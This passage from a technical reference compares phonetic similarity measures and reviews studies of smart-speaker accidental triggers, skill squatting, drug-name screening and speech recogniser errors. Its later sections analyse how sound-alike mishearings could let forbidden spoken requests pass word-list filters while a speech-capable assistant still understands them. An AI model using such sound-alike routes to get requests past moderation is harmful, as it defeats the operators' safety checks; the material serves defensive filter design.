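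The finer numbers did change, though. With the same model design, extra training on another speech collection raised the share of nasal substitutions (M, N and NG) that became plosives from 9% to 16%, which lowered the corresponding weight from 2.41 to 1.83.

*Phonemic similarity metrics to compare pronunciation methods* (Hixon, Schneider and Epstein, 2011) derives its weights without recordings, by counting how often one phone replaces another in trusted alternative pronunciations of the same word. These counts measure how much speakers vary, which is only a rough guide to what a listener will mishear.

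### Which phrase is spoken and which is heard

In the matrix above, listeners heard G as D 48% of the time and D as G 31% of the time. The weights are 0.74 and 1.17, so a spoken "go" is closer to "dough" than a spoken "dough" is to "go". Part of the difference arises because listeners tended to answer D. They wrote D 414 times, although the talkers said it only 376 times, and wrote G 249 times, although the talkers said it 308 times. A recogniser's preference for common words has a similar effect.

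A search therefore has to specify which phrase is spoken and which is recognised. In an accidental trigger, someone says the candidate and the device detects the target. When a filter misses a forbidden word, someone has said the target and the recogniser has transcribed it as the candidate. This swaps the roles of insertions and deletions. Schönherr and colleagues' low insertion weight applies to extra sounds from the speaker, but for a filter, the sounds a recogniser drops are deletions from the target. A developer using the published values to look for misses should probably swap the insertion and deletion weights.

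Errors made by a variant of Whisper, the recogniser that makes the side transcript in LiteLLM's procedure, give this some support. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*, found that about 37% of the variant's errors were deletions and about 4% were insertions. They counted words and phrases, so the ratio for phones could be different.

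### Describing sounds by their features

A phonetic feature is a property of how people make a sound, such as voicing or nasality. Miller and Nicely described 16 consonants with five features. S and Z differ in one (voicing), and S and M differ in all five. Counting the differences gives these pairs weights of 1 and 5, or 0.2 and 1 when scaled to a maximum of 1. The method needs no recordings, so it also works for rare phones and for languages with little data.

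A simple count gives every feature the same weight, as if all were equally easy to hear. ALINE, a program that Grzegorz Kondrak published in 2000 to line up related words from different languages, gives each feature its own weight. A difference in voicing counts for 10. A difference in place counts for 40 times the distance between the two sounds on a scale from the lips (1.0) to the throat (0.1). This puts S and Z 10 apart and S and M about 35 apart, which fits intuition well. D and T are 10 apart because they differ in voicing. D and G are also 10 apart, because their place values are 0.85 and 0.60, and 0.25 × 40 = 10. Yet Miller and Nicely's listeners mistook D for G 29 times as often as for T.

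Kondrak set ALINE's weights by hand to align words, not to predict mishearing, so this isn't really a fault in the algorithm. But it means a plausible feature table can be badly wrong about particular pairs.

### Learned embeddings

An acoustic embedding replaces the table of phone weights with distances between points. A neural network turns each recording of a word into a point, and training places recordings of the same word close together. A second network predicts from a word's phones or spelling where the points for its recordings would be. The distance between two words' points then measures how alike they sound.

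Jeon (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings*, gives that distance a meaning with a thought experiment. Record a great many people saying either "crater" or "creator", and pair up any recordings of the two words that are exactly identical. With 9 recordings of one word, 11 of the other and 4 such pairs, the similarity is 4/20 = 0.2. The maximum is 0.5. If recordings spread evenly around each word's point, and equally widely for every word, the similarity is approximately

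½ exp(−d² / 8σ²)

where d is the distance between the two points and σ is the spread. With σ = 1, two words at a distance of 2 score 0.30, and two words at a distance of 6 score 0.006.

The network takes in a whole word, so it can account for how neighbouring phones change each other, which a fixed table of costs can't. However, the formula is symmetric, and Jeon deliberately leaves asymmetric confusion aside.

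Jeon compared the two approaches on 10,000 words missing from a recogniser's vocabulary. The recogniser might write "invents" for "events", for example, and the program had to pick the nearest of the 10,000 missing words. Embeddings recovered the right word 55.5% of the time and phone edit distance 56.0%. Graded substitution costs gave exactly the same result as a cost of 1 for every substitution. But Jeon had derived the graded costs from embeddings of single phones, which were apparently so far apart that nearly every cost came out close to 1, so the experiment hardly tested weights that distinguish an S/Z substitution from an S/M one.

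Jeon also added up a wake word's similarity to all other words, counting common words more heavily. "Anne", for example, would be a poor wake word mainly because it sounds like the common word "and". Of five made-up wake words, "Kitt" had the highest expected confusion and "Computer" the lowest. Jeon did not test them on a device, and a second embedding, trained on different data, reversed the order of two of the five at some settings.

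### Trademarks

In *Some measures of phonetic similarity for use in legal trademark disputes* (presented at the phonetics congress ICPhS in 2023), Disner and van Heuven tested whether edit distance agrees with courts on whether two brand names sound too similar. For Phexxi and Imvexxy, one of their examples, the unweighted edit distance is 25% of the maximum possible for the pair. Weighting the edits by phonetic features lowers it to 12%, mostly because changing F to V then counts as 0.09 instead of 1.

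Disner and van Heuven found 51 American disputes that had depended largely on sound. Courts had judged 34 of the pairs too similar and 17 different enough. Feature-weighted distance, with a cut-off of 14.5%, matched the court's decision in 41 cases. Adding a count of shared pairs of neighbouring phones raised this to 42. However, a program that always answered "too similar" would have matched 34. The cut-off was also fitted to the same 51 cases, so it might do worse on new ones.

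Weighted and plain distances were also strongly correlated (0.92). Disner and van Heuven acknowledge that weighting had shown no improvement in earlier work, and recommend it partly because judges and juries would find it more convincing.

Of 4.3 million pairs of common English words, 1.2% fell below the cut-off. That share is small, but it gives each word about 35 neighbours on average, which is a lot for a filter to block.

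### Medicine names

This kind of search is already an established safety check for medicine names. Kondrak and Dorr describe a patient who needed an injection of Narcan, got Norcuron instead and went into cardiac arrest. Cases like this led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to screen proposed names against existing ones. The FDA's *Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA) Program* is free to use online and searches several lists of names, most of them updated monthly. The FDA's review of the name Entresto explains that the program converts a name to phonemes before comparing the sound. The program scores spelling separately, and the combined score is the average of the two.

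The FDA's *Best Practices in Developing Proprietary Names for Human Prescription Drug Products* (2020) sets the search threshold at a combined score of 55%. Pairs at 70% or above count as highly similar, and those in between as moderately similar. Averaging the sound and spelling scores makes sense for prescriptions, which people read as well as hear. It would be a poor choice for speech, because a pair scoring 80% for sound and 25% for spelling would average 52.5% and miss the threshold. POCA also lists the phonetic matches on their own, which is closer to what a speech filter would need.

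The FDA bases the 55% threshold on "validation work done on the POCA algorithms". For the claim that high scores mean more errors, it relies on its own monitoring of marketed medicines and on *Similarity as a risk factor in drug-name confusion errors* (Lambert, Lin, Chang and colleagues, 1999), a case-control study that applied 22 computerised measures to 1,127 pairs of confused names. According to the FDA, research shows that names involved in errors are more alike than other names. This is good support for ranking names by similarity, but weaker support for drawing the line at 70 rather than 65. A case-control study also can't show how often a pair with a given score will cause an error, because researchers choose the confused and unconfused pairs in advance.

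Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) say in *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates* that regulators' screening methods lack empirical validation. They turned to tests on people, and studied individual names rather than pairs because one name can be confused with several others. Hydroxyzine, for instance, can be confused with hydralazine, Hydrocet and Thorazine.

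Disner and van Heuven also tested their measures on 120 pairs of generic drug names that a panel of pharmacologists considered confusable and 2,428 other pairs. Feature-weighted distances did better than plain ones here. The best combination of sound measures classified 87.5% of the pairs correctly, but always answering "not confusable" would have scored 95%. The 12.5% error rate means about 318 wrong answers, so even if the method caught all 120 confusable pairs, only about 27% of the pairs it flagged would have been on the panel's list. The FDA avoids this problem by treating a score as the start of a review. Its staff also run simulated prescriptions and work through checklists, and they decide each name case by case.

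### Different people, recognisers and accents

Lovitt and Allen (2006), in *50 Years Late*, repeated Miller and Nicely's noise experiment with 23 new listeners and recordings of 18 talkers. In the 1955 data, voicing was the second most robust of the five features and place was the least robust. In the new data, place was second and voicing was last. S and Z also formed a clear confusable pair, which they had not in 1955. So "zoo" is a poor match for "Sue" in the old data and a good one in the new. Lovitt and Allen attribute the changes to differences between the people. The 1955 group were all women who knew each other and had trained heavily, while the new listeners had an hour's practice.

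Recognisers' errors can differ from those of the 1955 listeners in the same way. The *SimPhon Speech Test* (2025) used a recogniser to stand in for people with normal and impaired hearing, and the recogniser's characteristic errors included mixing up T with D and P with B. Both are voicing errors, which weights from the 1955 matrix would penalise very heavily.

Current recognisers still confuse similar sounds. Harrington and colleagues tested their Whisper variant on clean recordings of relaxed conversation by 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. Of roughly 790 substitutions, they judged 64% similar in sound to the original and another 5% identical, such as "seek" for "Sikh". In one Sikh religious phrase, the recogniser turned "Siri" into "silly", substituting L for R. The remaining 31.5% had little or no similarity. In one of these, "I were like" became "I don't like", an error that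 sensible phone weights would not predict and that probably occurred because the recogniser favoured standard grammar.

*PiDA* (2026), a paper on translating spoken Vietnamese, reports comparable counts for two recognisers. Excluding foreign terms and spelling variants, 81% of the weaker recogniser's substitutions were confusions of vowels, consonants or tones, compared with 69% of the stronger one's. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, but it would make sense for better recognisers to make fewer hearing errors, leaving a larger share that come from guessing.

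Accent also affects which errors are most common. In earlier tests that Harrington and colleagues describe, recognisers mostly left words out for speakers of Standard Southern British English and mostly substituted words for speakers from West Yorkshire. The relative weights of deletion and substitution would therefore have to differ between the two groups, even with the same software.

In principle, a developer could fit separate weights for each recogniser and accent, but this would take a lot of speech. Harrington and colleagues' 65 minutes of carefully checked recordings produced about 790 substitutions, roughly one for every two of the 1,482 weights in a full table.

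## How well did this search predict what smart speakers mishear?

To see whether phonetic distance predicts real mistakes, Schönherr and colleagues played 50,000 English words to smart speakers and recorded which ones activated them. For each wake word, they counted how many of these triggers were among the 100 nearest words. With weighted phones, the average was about 11, whereas 100 random words would usually have contained none.

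However, most triggers were too far from any wake word for the search to find them. So the search had fairly good precision (the share of listed words that wake the device) but poor coverage (the share of all triggers that are listed).

### Playing 50,000 words to the speakers

The study used 11 speakers from eight manufacturers. Seven had English wake words: four Amazon Echo Dots, each set to a different wake word, and one speaker each for the Google, Apple and Microsoft assistants. The other four had Chinese or German wake words. Schönherr and colleagues put the speakers in a soundproof chamber about a metre from a loudspeaker and taped a light sensor over each indicator light to record activations.

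They generated the 50,000 words with Google's text-to-speech service in ten American voices, half female and half male. A word counted as a trigger if it woke a device at least once. This produced 826 triggers. They ignored the wake words themselves and close relatives, such as "computed" for "Computer".

They calculated the phone weights with a separate speech recogniser, using forced alignment. For example, they measured how well a recording of "little" matched its correct phones (L, IH, T, AH, L), then removed AH from the list and measured again. The drop in the score showed how much deleting AH mattered in that word. For each phone, they averaged the drop over 100 words and ten voices. They calculated the weights for substitutions and insertions in a similar way. The weights therefore reflect how one recogniser responded to synthetic speech and don't draw on any smart speaker's errors.

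They used the triggers to fit the three factors for substitutions, deletions and insertions. They report trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which seems to conflict with the published factors of 1.46, 1.30 and 0.24. They probably rescaled the factors afterwards. The published factors average exactly 1, and 0.90, 0.80 and 0.15, which are all multiples of 0.05, give those factors when rescaled to average 1. Rescaling all three together doesn't change any ranking.

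To test the method on unseen wake words, the researchers fitted the factors to the triggers for eight wake words and ranked the dictionary entries for the ninth. (There are nine because the Google and Microsoft speakers each respond to two.) They compared three versions of the distance: one that counted every edit as 1, one that used the three factors, and one that used both the factors and the phone weights.

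| Wake word | Triggers to find | Unweighted | Factors only | Factors and phone weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 52 | 9 | 17 | 24 |
| Computer | 75 | 17 | 21 | 32 |
| Echo | 23 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Amazon | 12 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| OK Google | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hey Google | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hey Siri | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Hey Cortana | 38 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Cortana | 45 | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| **Total** | **255** | **56** | **70** | **96** |

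### Precision: one word in nine

The unweighted distance filled 6% of the 900 places in the nine lists with triggers. The three factors raised this to 8%, and the phone weights raised it to 11%. No method could have scored above 28%, because there were only 255 triggers to find. Nine random lists of 100 words would have contained, on average, about half a trigger in total, so even the unweighted distance was about 110 times better than chance.

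Most of the improvement came from the phone weights, which added 26 triggers, while the factors added 14. This is better evidence for graded weights than Jeon's experiment with missing vocabulary, where nearly all the substitution costs ended up the same.

With the weights, the total rose from 34 triggers to 80 for seven of the wake words but fell from 22 to 16 for Microsoft's two. Schönherr and colleagues don't explain the difference, but Microsoft's speaker was by far the easiest to wake by accident. In 13 days of television, news and recorded speech, it woke 198 times when nobody had said its wake word, while Apple's woke nine times. A detector that is so easy to trigger may respond to rough resemblances that the phone weights rank too low.

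The test also provides little evidence of whether factors fitted to one company's devices would work on another's. When "Alexa" was the held-out wake word, the factors were still fitted partly to "Computer", "Echo" and "Amazon", which the same company's software detects. The fitting procedure chose factors that improved the rank of the most distant trigger, whereas the test counted triggers in the top 100. Fitting directly for the top 100 might have given better lists.

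A ranking is useful mainly because it saves time. *LeakyPick* (Mitev, Pazii and colleagues, 2020), a study of devices that send audio over the internet, allowed seven seconds for each word. At that speed, playing 50,000 words in one voice takes about four days, and playing the nearest 100 takes about 12 minutes.

### Coverage: most triggers were out of reach

The 255 triggers in the table are only those that the method had some chance of finding. For each of the 826 triggers, Schönherr and colleagues checked whether any choice of factors would put it in the nearest 500 words, or 1% of the vocabulary. They even allowed factors tuned to that one word. Only 255 passed, and they dropped the rest because they wanted to study mistakes that phonetic similarity could explain. (Some of the loss may be due to the speakers with two wake words, since a sound-alike for "Hey Google" can be a long way from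 "OK Google".)

The best version of the distance found 96 triggers, which is 38% of the 255 but only 12% of the 826. A longer list would find more, but coverage would reach only 31% even with 500 words per wake word and factors tuned in hindsight to each trigger.

"Commuter" and "Peter" both triggered the speaker when its wake word was "Computer", but their scores are far apart. "Commuter" lacks only the P, so it scores 0.16 with the published factors and equal phone weights. "Peter", which woke the speaker during playback of ordinary recordings, lacks more than half of the wake word's phones. Turning "Computer" into "Peter" takes four deletions and a substitution, so it scores 0.83.

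A few triggers were sounds rather than words. A ringing phone in a sitcom woke the "Amazon" speaker, and a car horn in *The Simpsons* woke the "Alexa" speaker. Such triggers must be rare, since six hours of recorded noise didn't wake any speaker.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, found the same limit in a separate experiment. They played 134 hours of television to seven speakers, and the worst one activated by mistake 0.95 times an hour. Some of the dialogue that triggered the speakers sounded like the wake word, but in many cases there was no clear similarity.

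Mitev and colleagues played an Echo Dot words with about as many speech sounds as "Alexa", and some random words, and found 89 that woke it repeatedly. They converted each word to its Metaphone code and counted the edits between that code and the four-letter code for "Alexa" (ALKS). For 52 of the 89 words, this distance was three or more.

That figure overstates the problem a little. Metaphone distance counts every extra consonant as a full edit, and nine of the words were long ones such as "electrotelegraphic", which starts much like "Alexa" and then has many more consonants. But the short word "mixer" woke the device ten times out of ten in the final round. Its code (MKSR) is three edits from ALKS, and with phones and the published factors it scores 0.95, a worse match than "Peter" is for "Computer".

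*FakeWake* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2021) offers a possible reason. It used smart speakers' responses to guide its search. A program played made-up words to a device, kept the ones that woke it while sounding different from the wake word, and varied them to produce the next batch. In four hours it found 965 words for eight English and Chinese smart speakers. Many, such as "ilexsur", aren't real words, so searching a pronouncing dictionary would not have found them.

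Chen and colleagues found similar edit distances for these words and for others that had failed to wake the speakers. A classifier trained on the phones at each position told the two groups apart with more than 90% accuracy for most assistants. For "Alexa", the K and S in the middle had the most influence, and "mixer" has both. Edit distance can give K a high weight, but it gives every K in a wake word the same weight, regardless of its position or the sounds next to it.

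The comparison understates how well edit distance predicts triggers, because the program was designed to favour words that were far from the wake word. The table shows that distance clearly separates triggers from other words in an ordinary dictionary. Edit distance can also rank candidates for an untested device, whereas the classifier first needs many examples of what wakes that device.

The search is useful for finding examples of a fault because its precision is high, but its coverage is so low that a list with no triggers is only weak evidence that the device is free of faults. For example, none of the 200 words on the two Google lists woke the speaker, although the same vocabulary contained at least three that did.

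### Phrases from real conversation

Schönherr and colleagues also used the same text-to-speech service to test the phrases they had picked from the CHiME dinner-party transcripts, 100 of each length for every wake word. This time they had fitted the factors to all nine wake words together.

| Wake word | One word | Two words | Three words | All lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 16 | 12 | 10 | 38 |
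| Alexa | 7 | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| Hey Cortana | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Cortana | 7 | 5 | 6 | 18 |
| Amazon | 2 | 11 | 4 | 17 |
| Echo | 1 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| Hey Siri | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| OK Google | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hey Google | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All wake words** | **43** | **57** | **32** | **132** |

Of the 2,700 phrases, 132 (5%) woke a speaker. The rate for single words was less than half the rate with the 50,000-word vocabulary, probably because dinner guests use fewer different words, so the hundredth-nearest word is a poorer match. Two-word phrases did best overall and made the biggest difference for "Amazon" and "Echo", which few single words in the transcripts resembled.

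The phrases overlap a good deal, so the number of separate confusions is smaller than 132. "Parmesan", "just parmesan", "like parmesan" and "is that parmesan" all count as triggers for "Amazon". Schönherr and colleagues also didn't run an unweighted search on the transcripts, so the experiment can't show how much the weights helped with phrases.

### Human voices

Siegert (2021), in *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant*, tested whether these phrases also trigger the assistant when people say them. Volunteers recorded the 89 phrases that had woken Amazon's speakers. Removing incomplete sets left 5,251 recordings by 76 people, most of them not native English speakers. Siegert played each recording twice to an Echo Dot of the same generation as those in the original tests.

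Only 150 recordings (2.9%) woke the device. They covered 35 of the 89 phrases (39%). (Siegert gives 46.1%, but may have mistakenly divided by 76, the number of speakers.) The other 54 phrases never woke it for any speaker, though each was tried dozens of times.

Part of the drop comes from how success was counted. A word in the 50,000-word test needed to succeed in only one of ten voices, so a lower rate was expected for a single recording. Accents, laptop microphones and changes to Amazon's software could also have contributed. But synthetic speech probably makes some triggers look more reliable than they are. Mitev and colleagues found that some of their words woke the Echo Dot only in Google's synthetic voice, and could not reproduce the effect by saying the words themselves.

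Pitch seemed to matter too. Recordings that woke the device tended to have more varied intonation, but Siegert found no substantial difference in speaking speed or recording quality. Phone sequences leave out both pitch and speed. In *FakeWake*, speed made a large difference for Apple's speaker. Words that woke it on 94% of plays at normal speed did so on only 3% when the synthetic voice spoke more slowly, and 28% when it spoke faster. Google's speaker woke on more than 90% of plays at every speed tested.

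### Near misses and the second check

Even the same recording can wake a smart speaker on one play and not on the next. Schönherr and colleagues examined the software on an older Echo and found that the device scores each sound from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be the wake word. The device wakes if the score is above 0.57. If the score is between 0.1 and 0.57, it logs a near miss and sends nothing to Amazon. The threshold for waking drops to 0.43 while the device is playing music or in a call. When a sound scores close to the threshold, slight differences in background noise or in how the device divides up the audio can put it on either side.

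Schönherr and colleagues replayed the triggers from television, news and speech collections ten times each. About three-quarters of the triggers for the Amazon and Google speakers worked at least four times, while those for the Apple and Microsoft speakers were less reliable. Dubois and colleagues reported that most of their accidental activations did not recur when they played the same shows again. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Schönherr and colleagues included only triggers that worked in at least one of the ten replays.

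Waking the device is also only the first stage. The detector on a smart speaker has to be small (the Echo's model for "Computer" takes up less than 2 MB), so manufacturers add a larger recogniser in the cloud. Amazon introduced one in 2017, and Schönherr and colleagues found that Apple, Google and Microsoft also used one. When the device wakes, it starts sending audio to the cloud, where the recogniser checks for the wake word. If the recogniser doesn't find it, it signals the device to stop. This takes a second or two, during which the speaker uploads a short piece of the conversation.

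In the television, news and speech recordings, the cloud check rejected roughly half of the accidental triggers for most wake words. Microsoft's rejected all but 8 of 197. Schönherr and colleagues didn't report how many of the 96 dictionary words or 132 phrases would have passed the cloud check, so the precision figures apply only to the small detector on the device. A text filter depends on a full recogniser, which is more like the cloud check than the small detector.

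Examples on Schönherr and colleagues' project page suggest that the triggers that pass the cloud check aren't always the closest ones. "A letter", in an episode of *Game of Thrones*, passed both the device and cloud checks for "Alexa". "We like some privacy", from the same series, passed only the device check. If the score ignores the words before and after the match, as in keyword spotting, "a letter" scores 0.65 and "we like some privacy" scores 0.46, so the phrase that the cloud rejected was closer. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but a larger recogniser's ability to use the surrounding words, which a phone distance ignores, could explain one.

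### Consistent errors in Alexa's transcripts

Phone distance did better in a study of Alexa's transcription, as opposed to its wake-word detector. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) used recordings of 188 single words by 60 Americans from six dialect regions. They sent each recording to Alexa 50 times because it did not always transcribe the same file the same way. Of 572,319 transcripts, 68.9% were correct, which is low partly because a recogniser has no context for a word on its own.

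They looked for words that Alexa got wrong more than half the time, and for which one particular wrong answer made up more than half of the errors. There were 24. Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) later explained the errors as follows:

| Type of error | Words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same pronunciation, different word | 8 | "sail" → "sale" |
| Compound split in two | 2 | "outdoors" → "out doors" |
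| Misspelling | 1 | "preferably" → "preferrably" |
| One phone different | 10 | "luck" → "lock" |
| No clear explanation | 3 | "mill" → "no" |

In 21 of the 24 cases (88%), the wrong answer was at most one phone away from the spoken word. That coverage is far better than anything in the wake-word experiments, but it applies only to frequent, consistent errors. Another 18 words were misheard more than half the time, but with no single dominant error. Alexa transcribed "unadvised" in 147 different ways, including "hundred biased", and a search for close matches would have missed many of them.

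The ten one-phone errors also support graded weights. Seven replaced one vowel with another, as when "wet" became "what". Two confused D and T, which differ only in voicing, and one added a final phone, turning "loud" into "louder". None replaced a vowel with a consonant or confused two consonants as different as S and M.

Precision is harder to judge, because Kumar and colleagues didn't start with a list of predicted errors. It would probably be low if every word one phone away counted as a prediction. "Luck" is one phone away from "lock", but also from "lack", "lick", "look", "like", "duck", "love" and many others. A search by phonetic distance produces a shortlist that includes the actual error, but the recogniser's biases determine which candidate it writes.

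### Old devices and short-lived lists

All these tests took place between 2018 and 2021, and the devices' software may have changed since. Schönherr and colleagues warn on their project page that the examples may no longer work at home. Their 2020 preprint reported more than 1,000 verified triggers, but the journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2022), reported more than 350.

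Chen and colleagues showed that an update can quickly make such a list obsolete. They couldn't retrain a commercial detector, so they used an open-source one, Precise, trained on a few hundred recordings. Their "Alexa" version was much worse than a commercial product and wrongly accepted 22.9% of a dictionary of 49,822 words (about 11,400). After they retrained it on confusable words from a separate, much smaller list, it wrongly accepted 0.25% (about 125) and missed slightly fewer genuine uses of "Alexa".

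## When does a misheard phrase become a blind spot?

A smart speaker that wakes by mistake has already failed, but a speech recogniser's transcription error may do no harm, because the filter may still block the request, or the assistant may no longer understand it or may refuse it. The analysis below of how these possibilities combine is this reference's own, not a published result.

### Three different events

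Suppose again that a company has put "Siri" on its word list. Three things can go wrong:

| Event | Customer says | Customer means | Filter receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An innocent phrase heard as a forbidden one | "city" | a city | "Siri" | Over-blocking |
| A forbidden phrase heard as an innocent one | "Siri" | Siri | "city" | Possible miss |
| An innocent phrase used to mean something else | "city", as a nickname | Siri | "city" | Possible miss |

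Over-blocking is the counterpart of an accidental trigger, because in both cases someone says something innocent and a machine detects a phrase that nobody said. When the recogniser turns "Siri" into "city", it makes the opposite error, missing a word that the person said. The nearest wake-word equivalent is a speaker that doesn't respond when its owner says the wake word, and the searches for accidental triggers didn't cover such failures.

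With a nickname, the recogniser makes no error. *Words at Play* (2026), a test of whether speech models understand spoken puns, includes a joke about a nervous preacher with "sweaty psalms". A perfect transcript contains "psalms", and the listener has to work out that the joke depends on "palms", which differs by one speech sound. Some models repeat "psalms" when asked for the intended word. A better recogniser would not help a filter here, and a speech-native assistant gains little from the audio, because the speaker said "psalms". The same wording would work if someone typed it, so this is mainly a problem for text moderation.

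### Four conditions for a harmful miss

Start with a spoken request that the filter would block if it received the correct text. For a mishearing to get that request answered, four things have to happen:

1. The recogniser writes other words.
2. The filter passes those words.
3. The assistant still recovers the original meaning.
4. The assistant does not refuse.

A class of requests that meets the first three conditions is a blind spot. The fourth decides whether anyone gets a harmful answer out of it. If each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the chance of a harmful miss is the product of all four. Here is an example with invented numbers:

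| Condition | Cascade | Speech-native assistant with a side transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser writes other words | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Filter passes them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Assistant recovers the meaning | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Assistant does not refuse | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Harmful miss** | **0.002** | **0.018** |

Out of 1,000 forbidden requests, the recogniser mistranscribes 200, and the filter passes 100 of those. The cascade understands 10 of these 100 and answers 2, while the speech-native assistant understands 90 and answers 18. The recogniser and filter are identical in both columns, so the ninefold difference in answers comes entirely from how many requests the assistant understands.

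Phone distance is direct evidence only for the first condition, and imperfect evidence even for that. A list of close sound-alikes is a list of plausible transcripts, but it doesn't show what the filter or the assistant will do with them.

The invented 0.2 may be too high for everyday speech. *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI* (2025) reports recognition errors of any kind in 4.1% of utterances to a cooking and home-repair assistant on Alexa, based on one researcher's check of what people had said. Replacing 0.2 with 0.041 in the table lowers the results to about 0.0004 and 0.004. But many of those utterances were probably short commands such as "next" and "go back", which are easier to recognise than an unusual name. When Kumar and colleagues played words to Alexa one at a time, it got 31% of them wrong.

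### How a bad transcript defeats the request

In a cascade, a transcription error that makes the filter miss a request often makes the assistant miss it too. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of voice commands played against background chatter. In one case the speaker said "Heat down" and Whisper wrote "Feet down", so the cascade produced an instruction to deactivate "feet". A filter for heating commands would have missed this one, but the heating would not have changed.

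A single wrong character can be enough. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, gave language models a passage of text and a transcribed question about it. In one example, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became a question about the calendar of the "first dynasty". Across 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, the model's answer matched the reference exactly 53% of the time, compared with 73% for correct text. (The 73% covers the whole test set, so the questions were not the same.)

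That still leaves many requests that survive an error, which might make 0.1 look too low for the cascade's recovery chance. However, the table needs the recovery chance for transcripts that have already passed the filter, and those tend to be the worst ones. Suppose half of the recogniser's errors are slight and half are severe:

| Invented example | Slight errors | Severe errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
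| Filter passes the transcript | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Language model recovers the meaning | 90% | 2% | 46% |

The language model recovers 46% of all the misheard requests, but only 11% of those whose transcripts pass the filter. Nine out of ten transcripts that pass contain severe errors. Multiplying the 50% average pass rate by the 46% average recovery rate would therefore overstate the number of blind-spot requests about fourfold.

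This protection depends on the filter and the language model both being good at interpreting the same phrases. It weakens if the language model is much more capable than the filter or has more context.

### When context repairs the error

Suppose a customer says, "I'm choosing between Alexa and Apple's assistant", and then asks a question that the recogniser transcribes as "Is city any good?" A language model with the whole conversation has a fair chance of working out that the customer meant Siri, but a word-list filter that checks one turn at a time has only "city" to compare with its list. The cascade can then have a blind spot, even though both programs received the same transcript of the latest turn.

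A misheard word is easier to recover from in a long request than in a short one. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) replaced words in written test questions with homophones and found that the accuracy of five models fell by only 0.4%. They made at most three replacements per question and caution that the test may have been gentle, but a long question also has many other words that help a model work out the intended one. When they rewrote the questions in a compressed style, accuracy fell by 24%, or by 15% when they counted only questions that had kept their meaning. "Heat down" is a highly compressed request, with only one other word to help a model if either is misheard.

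Misheard words are harder to recover when they are rare. In *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*, Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025) asked language models to correct transcripts of read and spontaneous speech. On one set of read sentences, GPT-4o-mini reduced a weak recogniser's word error rate from 20.5% to 11.6%. With a stronger recogniser, it raised the rate slightly, from 5.6% to 6.0%. The language models often failed to restore less frequent words, which are the ones recognisers tend to get wrong. Many terms a company might put on a word list, such as brand names and medicines, are rare in ordinary speech.

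A model can sometimes use sound as well as context. *PunGraph* (2026), a method for interpreting puns, gives a language model a sentence about "staying musically octave" and a list of similar-sounding words, including "octet", "optic" and "active". The sound narrows the choice, and the context makes "active" the best fit. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) tested this without supplying a list. It replaced the characters in Chinese idioms with others pronounced the same and asked models for the original. GPT-4o recovered 62%, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, recovered 98%. For puns in full sentences, the figures were 71% and 81%.

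GPT-4o did much better when Yue and colleagues split the idiom task into two steps. It wrote the pronunciation correctly 99.6% of the time and found the idiom from its pronunciation 94.6% of the time. So the model could do both steps but often failed to combine them when asked for the answer directly. Reasoning models often work through the pronunciation unprompted, which suggests that the cascade's recovery chance will rise as assistants reason more.

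These conditions are favourable, though, because the models had been told there was a sound-alike to find. A general warning is much less useful. Jung and Choi added a note saying that the question came from a speech recogniser and might contain errors, and asked the models to infer the original intent. This changed the results for the two largest models by less than one percentage point. Both smaller models did worse, one by more than three points.

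### Does a speech-native assistant hear better?

The 0.9 in the table is based on the assumption that the assistant usually understands speech that the side transcript gets wrong. Choi and colleagues provide some support for this, reporting that a speech-native model given the recording of "Heat down" correctly produced an instruction to lower the heating.

Their overall results suggest a lower number. On one set of smart-home commands, the larger of their two cascades made no errors when given correct text, so all its failures on speech came from the transcript. With clean recordings, the cascade got 98.3% of commands right and the matching speech-native model got 99.3%. With chatter as loud as the speaker, the scores were 60.2% and 65.8%. The net gain was therefore 57% of the cascade's failures in clean speech and only 14% in heavy noise. (The speech-native model may have recovered more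 than this while failing on other commands that the cascade got right.)

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) gives a reason to expect speech-native models and cascades to share mistakes. Billa compared speech-native models with cascades built on the same language models, and examined the internals of two of the speech-native ones. Words from the transcript appeared in their later layers, and removing the text information reduced their accuracy to almost nothing. In effect, these two models were making their own transcripts. One of them, Ultravox, made the same error as Whisper on a question about a "mountie". Both systems ended up with "Amante", lost the clue that the question was about Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

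When Ultravox and its matching cascade both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. In 81% of these cases, both systems had the right words and the language model made the mistake. The overlap therefore mostly reflects their shared language model rather than shared mishearing.

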